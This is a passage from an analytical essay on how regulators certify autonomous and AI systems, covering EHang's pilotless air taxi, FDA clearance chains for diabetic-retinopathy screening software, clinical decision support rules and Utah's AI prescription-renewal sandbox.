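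The announcement was wrong, since both pilots were conscious. They let the system carry on as a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, and it landed the plane without injuring anyone. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025)). So the system was used in a real emergency, but the landing did not test the case for which Garmin designed it, in which nobody on board can step in.

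One success is very little evidence of reliability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who knew nothing else would put the chance of a second success at two in three. The case for Autoland therefore rests almost entirely on what engineers knew about the software before anyone needed it, and they lack that kind of knowledge about a learned system.

### EHang's pilotless air taxi

China has approved a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 rotors that takes off and lands vertically. People at a ground control station supervise it. EHang applied for a type certificate in December 2020, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued it on 12 October 2023.

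When EHang applied, there were no rules for such an aircraft. China said so in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper it presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The CAAC used a clause in its certification procedures to write special conditions for this one aircraft instead of refusing the application. It opened a draft for comment in December 2021, according to eVTOL News' *CAAC Approves Special Conditions for EHang* (2022), and issued the final text in February 2022, more than a year after the application.

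The Chinese text is 32 pages long (AIN, 2022). It covers familiar subjects such as structural strength and fire protection, and others that matter more without a pilot, such as what happens if the data link fails and how the aircraft detects and avoids obstacles. Some passages seem to come from rules for piloted aircraft, such as the requirement that the EH216-S be controllable "without requiring exceptional piloting skills, alertness, or strength". Several requirements describe a result without giving a number, and EHang had to demonstrate each one by a method that the CAAC approved, which left a good deal to the CAAC's judgement.

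According to *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S* (Macey, 2023), EHang made more than 40,000 test flights for adjustments, and the formal compliance tests covered more than 450 items in 65 categories. These tests included crashworthiness, data links, software simulation and flight performance, and engineers deliberately introduced faults and interference. The results are substantial evidence that the aircraft tolerates the failures its designers anticipated.

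It is weaker evidence of a low accident rate, because the design was presumably changing during the adjustment flights and Macey gives no count of failures. By August 2026 EHang reported nearly 100,000 safe flights for the whole EH216 series. By the 3/n rule, that many flights without an accident would rule out only rates above about one in 33,000. That rate is roughly 80 times the fatal crash rate of airliners, though airliner flights are much longer and carry far more people.

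The CAAC made up for some of this uncertainty by restricting where the aircraft may fly. The *Type Certificate Data Sheet* sets these limits:

- daylight only, with no known or forecast rain, snow, thunderstorms, icing, sandstorms or thick fog
- airspace set apart from other traffic, over sparsely populated areas
- no more than 120 metres above the ground, and always within sight of the remote crew
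- at least two remote operators
- no operation on water, including emergency landings

Each limit removes something EHang would otherwise have had to prove. For instance, an aircraft in its own airspace does not need to be good at avoiding airliners, and if it crashes, it is unlikely to hit anyone on the ground. The limits protect the two passengers much less. They also keep the certificate from being an approval of air taxis over a busy city, although the name suggests that it is one.

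EHang's joint venture in Hefei received an operating certificate in 2025. The certificate allows sightseeing flights along pre-approved routes in one park, but not a wider taxi service (businessaviation.aero's *EHang Receives Air Operator Certificates for Its EH216-S*). The company had made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September 2026, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026).

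Even so, it could not sell tickets to the public. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily, explains that this needs a further approval. That approval has been delayed, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay an "indefinite regulatory stall". EHang's chief executive said the cause was a serious accident in late June to a piloted light aircraft, although that aircraft had no direct connection with EHang's. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) reported that regulators had become more cautious about all low-altitude aviation. EHang's finance chief added that the policies for commercial passenger flights were still incomplete. More test flights may not help the company much, because neither obstacle comes from doubts about its aircraft.

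EHang is asking other countries to build on the Chinese certificates. Its programme aims to take a country from evaluation to service in as little as four months, and Sri Lanka is its first member (Daleo, 2026, *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally*). In November Sri Lanka approved test flights, and its aviation minister and his deputy were the first passengers (Xinhua, 2026, *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service*). As with the Dutch approval of Tesla's software, acceptance by countries that rely on the first authority's work adds little independent evidence.

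### Adding a requirement after the application arrives

Aviation authorities, including the FAA, can use special conditions to add requirements after an application arrives. Most of the agencies in the earlier cases did not have this power or did not use it. A special condition must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and the applicant must meet it like any other requirement in the certification basis. If the applicant cannot, the FAA can lawfully refuse approval on that ground.

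The official in the first delivery-robot town had no such power. If the statute there had also allowed special conditions for novel features, the official could have treated the learned vision system as one and required the robot to detect a person lying on the pavement. The firm would have known what it had to prove and had time to prove it before the decision.

A special condition does not specify how to show that it has been met. The official could quickly write "must detect people in any posture", but the firm and the authority would still have to agree on a test. If they could not, the robot would not be allowed on the pavement. A special condition can therefore block a system that would otherwise have been approved without an agreed test.

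Writing rules for one applicant also raises a fairness problem. An authority that works closely with the applicant may shape the rules around what the design can already do. Macey reports that the CAAC and EHang worked out a certification basis and means of compliance "tailored to" the aircraft's features. A later applicant may face different demands that it cannot easily predict. Lietzan made a similar complaint about drug and tobacco standards that the FDA develops case by case.

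In 2022, when several companies were already seeking approval for piloted air taxis, the FAA began to treat these aircraft as a special class instead of as small aeroplanes with special conditions. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that regulatory gaps and a lack of consensus inside the FAA had slowed its progress.

Defenders of special conditions can answer that regulators cannot write a general rule until they have experience with the first few designs. Waiting for one would keep every pilotless aircraft out of service, while using the old rules unchanged would leave the new dangers uncovered. The process can also be public. The CAAC asked for comments on its draft and published the result, which it plans to develop into standards for other pilotless passenger aircraft. The FAA also normally publishes its special conditions for comment.

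This reply is convincing about the requirements but less so about the methods for meeting them. Anyone can read that the EH216-S must be controllable, but outsiders will find it much harder to learn which tests the CAAC accepted as proof and whether a rival would have to pass the same ones. Publishing the accepted methods, without the manufacturer's confidential designs, would answer much of the objection.

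### Pirker's drone

An authority can add conditions only if someone has to apply to it. Raphael Pirker did not ask the FAA before he flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia in 2011 to make a promotional video. The agency alleged that he flew it close to people and buildings, and proposed a $10,000 penalty under its rule against careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

In March 2014 an administrative law judge dismissed the case. He held that the rule did not apply to model aircraft, and that the FAA's policy statements about commercial drones did not bind the public. For some months it was therefore unclear whether the FAA had any enforceable rule against flying a small drone dangerously.

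The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the decision that November. It held that "aircraft" in the law means any device used for flight in the air, with or without people on board. The board sent the case back to determine whether the flight had been reckless, but Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation. The FAA's general rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016.

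## Diagnostic AI cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Pirker could fly his drone without applying to anyone, but an American company that wants to sell software for diagnosing disease usually has to apply to the FDA first, although some medical software falls outside the legal definition of a device. Most applicants show that their software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, rather than proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices then on the agency's list, or 96%, had come through 510(k).

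### From predicate to clearance

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device of a kind not sold before 28 May 1976 starts in Class III, where it needs full pre-market approval. The default is therefore prohibitive, as it is for new drugs. A 510(k) submission gets a device out of Class III in five steps:

1. The maker chooses a predicate device, meaning one already lawfully on the market. It may not choose a device that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated.
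2. The maker shows that both devices have the same intended use. The FDA judges this from the proposed labelling.
3. The maker compares the technology. If there is no significant change in design, materials, energy source or other features, the devices are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the maker supplies data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. The difference also must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
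5. The FDA issues an order finding the device substantially equivalent or not.

A maker that cannot find a predicate has two other routes.

| Route | Suitable devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate |
| De Novo | New types with low to moderate risk | General and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
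| Pre-market approval | Those that stay in Class III | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective, normally from well-controlled studies |

General controls apply to all devices. Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new device can serve as a predicate for others.

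The FDA can decline a De Novo request if nobody can develop special controls that would reduce the risks enough. The lack of an agreed assessment method can therefore be a ground for refusal, which the York programme found missing elsewhere.

### What the FDA may ask for

The FDA can also refuse a 510(k) submission if it finds that the intended use differs from the earlier device's, that the technology raises different questions, or that the data do not show equal safety and effectiveness. California's utilities commission had no comparable grounds for refusal when it considered Cruise.

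But the U.S. Code limits how much evidence the FDA can demand. When a device's technology differs from the earlier device's, the agency may request only "the minimum required information that would support a determination" of equivalence, and it must consider the least burdensome way to show that equivalence. The agency also generally cannot withhold a decision because the maker's factory breaks manufacturing rules, unless the violation could seriously endanger health.

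To establish equivalence, a new device is compared only with its predicate. If the predicate reached the market with little evidence, the FDA cannot refuse its successor merely because nobody knows how well either of them works. The agency could move the whole type of device into a stricter class, but it would first have to publish a proposal, convene an expert panel and consider public comments.

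### The first device in the chain

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Early treatment can prevent most of the harm, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic test patients without a clinician reading the retinal images. When its maker, IDx, applied to the FDA in January 2018, no autonomous diagnostic AI was on the US market in any field of medicine, so IDx used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device.

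The main evidence comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which lists IDx among its authors' affiliations. At ten primary care sites, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

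Professional photographers then took wider and better images with a different camera. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade counted as correct. The table covers the 819 people who had a result from both the readers and the software.

| | Readers found disease | Readers found no disease |
|---|---|---|
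| **Software detected disease** | 173 | 65 |
| **Software did not detect disease** | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. The researchers had recruited some patients with high blood sugar to find more cases. After correcting for this, they estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

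IDx had discussed its targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand. The sensitivity estimate met its target, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading from the readers.

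The software detected everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy, so its misses were less dangerous than its sensitivity alone suggests. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked directly into patients' eyes had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software was not obviously worse than the usual examination.

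### Why this test was feasible

Engineers cannot feasibly measure a driverless car's death rate before it goes into service, but IDx could measure sensitivity with a few hundred patients. The number of diseased patients needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 87% to within five percentage points takes about 174 patients with the disease. If 12% of the people tested have it, researchers need to test about 1,450 people. If 24% have it, they need about 725, which is why IDx recruited patients with high blood sugar.

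The trial was also easier to judge than a drive through a city, because experts could determine the correct answer for each patient and the software could give only a few outputs. The test measured the result directly, so the developers did not need to write down what every diseased retina looks like, which they could not have done.

The consequences of an error matter too. According to *IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary, the agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly and that repeat screening would give another chance to detect a missed case. A false alarm normally leads to an eye examination the patient should have had anyway.

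The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018 and wrote special controls for all software of this type. Makers must supply a hazard analysis, test the software clinically under the expected conditions of use, and report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. They must also train operators, test whether the training works, and warn users about the software's limits. The special controls established an agreed way to measure performance but do not set a minimum sensitivity.

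### The eye-screening systems that followed

Eyenuk, the next maker, started its trial of EyeArt before IDx-DR was authorised. According to Innolitics, it designed the trial for a De Novo request because no predicate (an earlier device for comparison) existed. By the time Eyenuk applied in 2020, it could use IDx-DR as the predicate, though it had gathered its evidence for the harder De Novo route.

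AEYE Health also compared its system, AEYE-DS, with IDx-DR, and later makers' updates used the makers' own earlier versions as predicates.

| System and year | Compared with | People in the main analysis or study | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | None (De Novo) | 819 | 87% |
| EyeArt, 2020 | IDx-DR | 655 | 93–100%, depending on the group |
| AEYE-DS, 2022 | IDx-DR | 531 | 93% |
| EyeArt 2.2, 2023 | EyeArt, 2020 | 171 | 94–96%, depending on the camera |
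| AEYE-DS with a handheld camera, 2024 | AEYE-DS, 2022 | 317 and 362, in two studies | 92% and 93% |

All of these makers tested their systems on patients and compared the results with expert grading. The evidence behind these clearances is much stronger than the legal minimum for 510(k), largely because the special controls required clinical data from every later device.

The estimates do not prove that the newer systems are better. AEYE-DS detected 53 of the 57 people with the disease in its 2022 trial, and the confidence interval for that rate, 83% to 97%, overlaps with that of IDx-DR. The patients also differed, since AEYE Health did not seek out people at higher risk.

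*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written by AEYE Health staff and others, criticises IDx-DR for falling below a "meaningful threshold" of 90% sensitivity. The lower confidence bounds in the paper's own three studies are between 79% and 83%. The title gives a total of more than 1,200 patients, but the 317 people in the second study also took part in the first, so there were about 900 different people.

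The comparison with a predicate mattered most for a second mode of AEYE-DS, which uses two pictures of each eye instead of one. Its specificity was 88.6%, but the lower confidence bound was 85.2%, below the company's goal of 87%. The FDA still cleared both modes, and the 88.6% was close to the 89.5% it had accepted for IDx-DR. AEYE Health argued in its summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, that the increase in false alarms "does not involve any risks". That is too strong, because unnecessary referrals take up appointments.

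Updates can need much less new evidence. According to Innolitics, the maker of IDx-DR said that the changes in one revision did not affect clinical performance, and referred back to the original trial. For EyeArt 2.2, Eyenuk changed how the software checks picture quality and added a camera, so it ran a new study (FDA, 2023). As with a driverless car, the regulator has to decide whether the old evidence still applies after an update, but for these devices a new study of a few hundred people can settle any doubt.

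The newest system in this class is iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared on 2 July 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*.

The systems' safety in use is harder to judge. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists one adverse event report for the class, from 2025. A missed case might go unnoticed for years, and the patient might never connect it with the software. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the first two systems handled less than 0.1% of American screenings several years after authorisation. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports the maker's claim that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, but clinics that have the software may not use it much.

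### How a chain can drift

Small differences between devices can add up along a predicate chain. In a hypothetical example, a first device detects 90% of cases and its successor detects 87%. A trial with 200 diseased patients for each device could easily miss this difference, because chance alone would often produce a gap of three percentage points. If every new device were compared only with the one before it and lost another three points, the fifth successor would detect 75%.

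If each device is compared only with its predicate, a series of comparisons could hide a large total decline in performance. The eye-screening systems have some protection against this because each trial used expert grading as an independent reference, so a reviewer can see a device's own sensitivity as well as its similarity to a predicate.

Drift can also happen across tasks, because the law requires a device to have the same intended use as its predicate but not to describe that use identically. Eyenuk's submission for EyeArt 2.2 described the intended use of this whole class as screening "to identify retinal diseases or conditions". A maker of software for another retinal disease could argue that its product has the same intended use as IDx-DR, although finding that disease might require different evidence. Congress recognised the general problem in 1997, when it told the FDA to issue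 guidance on when a specific use falls outside a predicate's general use.

The FDA could reject such an argument by finding that the new disease raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, so how well the statute prevents drift depends on how strictly reviewers apply that phrase. EyeArt added a separate result for vision-threatening retinopathy, but this was a more severe form of the same disease, and Eyenuk measured how well EyeArt detected it.

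The FDA can also clear a device whose technology differs considerably from that of the earlier device. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports a 510(k) clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The software helps find collapsed lungs, lung nodules and other chest abnormalities. IDx-DR checks for only one condition, but testing software that looks for several requires enough patients with each, which is difficult when a condition is rare.

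### Evidence about AI devices as a group

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 in its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The list is incomplete because the agency identifies devices partly from the wording of public summaries.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 and searched for related trials and publications. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow a plan set in advance. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

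Makers probably did more testing than these numbers show. A search of registries and journals can miss an unregistered study or one that appears only in an FDA summary. Many makers also test their software on stored images, which can be informative. A death rate is also not always the right measure for a diagnostic tool. The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy rather than whether fewer people went blind, because measuring blindness would have required years of follow-up and the result would also have depended on whether patients received treatment.

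But testing on stored images can make software look better than it is. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the better reference images in the clinical trial and partly to pictures taken by newly trained staff. If IDx had submitted only the laboratory result, the FDA would have had a much higher estimate of how well the software would perform in use.

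*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that 510(k) does not require prospective testing on people, so many AI devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

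This association does not prove that better trials would have prevented the recalls. A maker may have run tests it did not report, and one that reports little may also have other weaknesses. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault, so a widely used device may be recalled more often than a worse one that few hospitals use. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about using poorly documented devices as predicates.

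The cohort study found few devices that had been formally withdrawn. The statute bars a device from serving as a predicate only if the FDA removes it or a court condemns it, so a voluntary recall alone does not stop other makers from using it.

### Whether the savings justify the weaker test

The best argument for 510(k) is that a small change should not require a full new investigation. If a maker adds a second camera to a well-tested eye-screening system, reviewers can focus on whether the pictures are good enough. Requiring full approval for every such change would delay improvements, and some makers might leave a worse version on the market to avoid the cost.

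The FDA also says that its review covers more than resemblance to earlier devices. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency said the 950 devices then on its list had undergone "a focused review" of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the people studied were diverse enough for the intended use.

The eye-screening chain gives less support to the claim that 510(k) is faster. The FDA took 89 days to grant the De Novo request for IDx-DR, 143 days to clear EyeArt, and 220 to clear iPredict-DR. These calendar-day counts may include time the makers spent answering questions. IDx-DR also had an expedited review because the FDA had designated it a "Breakthrough Device" (University of Iowa, 2018). Three cases cannot show which route is usually faster, but they suggest that the main benefit for later makers was knowing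 what evidence to collect.

The main argument against the route is that a device lacking evidence can be used to clear the next one. Lunde notes that many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation themselves. Each maker in a chain of clearances can show that its device resembles the previous one, even if nobody has established that the first one helps patients.

The objection is convincing for chains of comparison without a clinical testing requirement, but not for the retinal systems, whose special controls let the FDA insist on clinical evidence even though the makers use 510(k). The quality of the first authorisation therefore matters more than the name of the route, because an agency that writes weak special controls for the first device will have weaker grounds for refusing later ones.

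Generative AI may be hard to clear by comparison with earlier devices. Software that writes a free-text diagnosis has no obvious predicate, and it can make errors that sensitivity and specificity for one disease would not capture. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency asked in an August discussion paper how to assess such devices before and after they reach the market (FDA, 2026).

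### Agreeing on software changes in advance

The special controls for retinal software require makers to have a protocol describing which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx's protocol identified the changes that would require a new 510(k) submission, but it did not authorize major changes.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise specified future changes along with the original device, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes each change, explains how it will be developed and tested, and assesses its benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the maker can introduce it without another submission.

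For example, a maker might ask for permission to add new cameras to an eye-screening system. The plan could specify the minimum picture quality, require a study of 200 diseased patients and set a lower confidence bound of 85% for sensitivity. The FDA would settle this pass mark before there were any results. If a new camera then achieved only 83%, the maker would have to leave it out or return to the agency.

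Such a plan works best for changes the maker can foresee and measure. It would not cover a disease the maker had not included, and the FDA would depend on the maker to test honestly. iPredict-DR has no authorised plan, so makers do not always use this option, even for recent devices.

### ChestLink and Europe's route

The European Union does not require a predicate. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks whether the maker has met general safety and performance requirements and has enough clinical evidence. The maker can rely on data from an equivalent device under some conditions, but equivalence is not the basic test for admission. (The equivalence rule that the Dutch authority applied to Tesla belongs to vehicle law.)

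In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink signs off an image only when it has very high confidence that there is no abnormality. It sends the rest, including the difficult cases, to radiologists, but nobody routinely checks the images it clears.

Hospitals can test this kind of autonomy by having radiologists re-read a sample of the cleared images. If they find no serious misses in 3,000 images, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of one serious miss per 1,000. A study of that size is manageable, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

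In September 2026 the company Vara received certification in 32 European countries for a similar system that reports normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Cancer is much rarer among people screened for it than retinopathy is among people with diabetes, so measuring how many cancers such software misses requires far more patients than the IDx-DR trial did.

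## Medical AI outside device approval

The FDA can demand evidence only about products that count as medical devices. Some medical software goes unreviewed because Congress removed it from that category, and some because the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the rules against it. In Utah, an AI has handled prescription renewals since January 2026 because the state agreed to suspend some of its own rules. The regulator has different powers in each of these situations, though a patient may see no difference between them.

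| Situation | Example | Does the product break a rule? | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law excludes the product | Software that lists treatments for a doctor and explains why | No | Congress changes the law |
| The regulator chooses not to enforce | Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation | Possibly | The agency changes its policy |
| The regulator grants a temporary waiver | Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | Not a waived one, if the company keeps to its agreement | The term runs out, or either side withdraws |

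Lawyers call a decision not to enforce a rule "enforcement discretion", and a programme of temporary waivers for new products a "regulatory sandbox".

### The exclusion for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, removed several kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that helps clinicians make decisions is outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

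1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend anyone to "rely primarily" on it.

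The eye-screening systems fail the first criterion because they analyse pictures of the retina. None of the criteria concerns accuracy. A program that often recommended the wrong drug could meet all four, as long as it made its recommendations to a doctor and explained them. The exclusion therefore relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, much as Tesla's approval relies on the driver. This is sensible if doctors have the time and knowledge to check the software, but like drivers, they may stop checking when it is nearly always right.

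### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. Such guidance describes the agency's current thinking but is not legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could stay outside the device rules only if it offered a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now does not intend to enforce those rules when software gives one recommendation, provided that only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define that phrase. The maker therefore makes the first judgement about whether a second option would be appropriate, and nobody has to check that judgement before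 the product goes on sale.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that some of its conditions went beyond the statute and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). If they were right about software that gives a single recommendation, the law had excluded it from device regulation all along. The FDA avoided conceding this by choosing enforcement discretion, which a later administration could end without going to Congress.

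The FDA issued a second guidance document the same day, on low-risk general wellness products. According to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency indicated that it would not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure things such as blood pressure or blood glucose. AI News' *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions* reported that the FDA had previously warned Whoop, a maker of wearable sensors, that it could not market a blood-pressure feature without authorisation. The new policy does not cover a product sold to diagnose high blood pressure, even if it contains the same sensor as a wellness product.

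A day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance had described how makers could show that a program's output was clinically meaningful and accurate. Its withdrawal did not change the statute, but it left makers with less general advice on how to test their products.

### What makers say their products are for

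The statute defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Under FDA regulations, intended use depends on the maker's intent, which the agency infers from evidence such as labels, advertising and the product's design. How people use the product carries less weight. For example, a company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use.

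Suppose a hospital buys software that reads a patient's diagnoses, allergies and current drugs, then suggests three treatments for high blood pressure, citing a guideline for each and explaining its ranking. The law excludes this software from the definition of a medical device because it uses no images, is meant for doctors and shows its reasoning. If it suggested only one drug, it would depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion to avoid device requirements. If it also analysed the patient's electrocardiogram, it would fail the first criterion and count as a device.

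A general chatbot might tell someone who describes chest pain that the cause is probably indigestion. The decision-support exclusion cannot apply, because the chatbot is advising a patient and not a professional. But the chatbot is probably not a device in the first place, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its maker sells it for writing, research and conversation and tells users not to treat its answers as medical advice. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised the chatbot as a way for people to find out what is wrong with them.

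Doctronic's free chatbot is closer to the line between informing patients and diagnosing them. In its application to Utah, the company called it the world's best AI health assistant and said it had handled more than 14 million chats since September 2023. The company also described the service as giving people health information, and offered them a video visit with a doctor for $39. Which side of the line the chatbot falls on depends partly on which of these descriptions a regulator emphasises.

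A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is more clearly a device, because its maker claims that it treats a disease. The exclusion does not cover it because its advice goes to the patient. Without a predicate, it would probably need De Novo authorisation. But the company could sell the same software as a companion that helps people unwind, which is the kind of claim the wellness policy allows for low-risk products. Someone with severe depression might download either version and have the same conversation with it.

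The FDA can consider a product's design as well as its label. If the "companion" opened with a standard depression questionnaire, that would suggest a medical purpose. But the agency would have to notice the product and build a case after its release, whereas the maker of the therapy version has to prove its case beforehand. A company can therefore avoid having to prove its case before release by claiming less about its product.

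### Two advisory meetings on generative AI

The FDA has asked outside experts how it should assess software that generates free text. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI in medical devices. One problem was that a model can make false statements fluently and confidently. Another was that it may answer the same question differently each time, so a correct answer in a test does not guarantee a correct one later. Many products also run on another company's foundation model, and an update to that model could change how the product behaves.

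In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI for mental health, using the hypothetical example of a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. The main dangers included the chatbot failing to recognise that a user was suicidal and failing to bring in a human in time. These failures are harder to measure than the sensitivity of an eye test, because signs that a user is suicidal may emerge only over several conversations, and researchers cannot ethically leave suicidal people alone with a chatbot to see what it does.

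The committee only advises, and the FDA has not turned the committee's discussions into an agreed test. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The lack of an agreed test therefore mainly burdens companies that declare a medical purpose. They have to persuade the FDA without knowing what would satisfy it, while companies with general chatbots can serve the same patients without applying.

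### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax state rules for a particular AI product. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. One agreement to relax rules covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

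Doctronic's agreement lets its AI renew prescriptions for people who live in Utah. The published text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept that title although the parties signed it in October 2025. It was to last twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. The state's licensing division agreed to relax three sets of rules:

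- It will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.
- It will accept Doctronic's own procedures in place of some telehealth rules, and the AI does not have to give patients their medical records.
- It will not discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal when they have had no contact with the patient.

Federal law, privacy law and a patient's right to sue still apply. Like the FDA's policy, much of the waiver is a promise not to enforce rules, but the waiver applies to one company, imposes conditions and expires. The office can also end the agreement with Doctronic at any time "and for any reason". California's utilities commission, by contrast, had no published criterion under which it could refuse Cruise for blocking fire engines. The York programme's explanation does not fit Utah's approval, because Utah had no agreed test but was free to refuse.

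To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software compares the details with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. The agreement covers 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, statins and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances and injections.

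Doctors' involvement decreases in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, checked monthly |

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what results would allow it to move to the next phase. The samples that doctors check are also small. If they checked one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and found none dangerous, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates of dangerous renewals above about one in 83. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month in phase 3 and ten were dangerous, doctors who checked a random 5% would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten.

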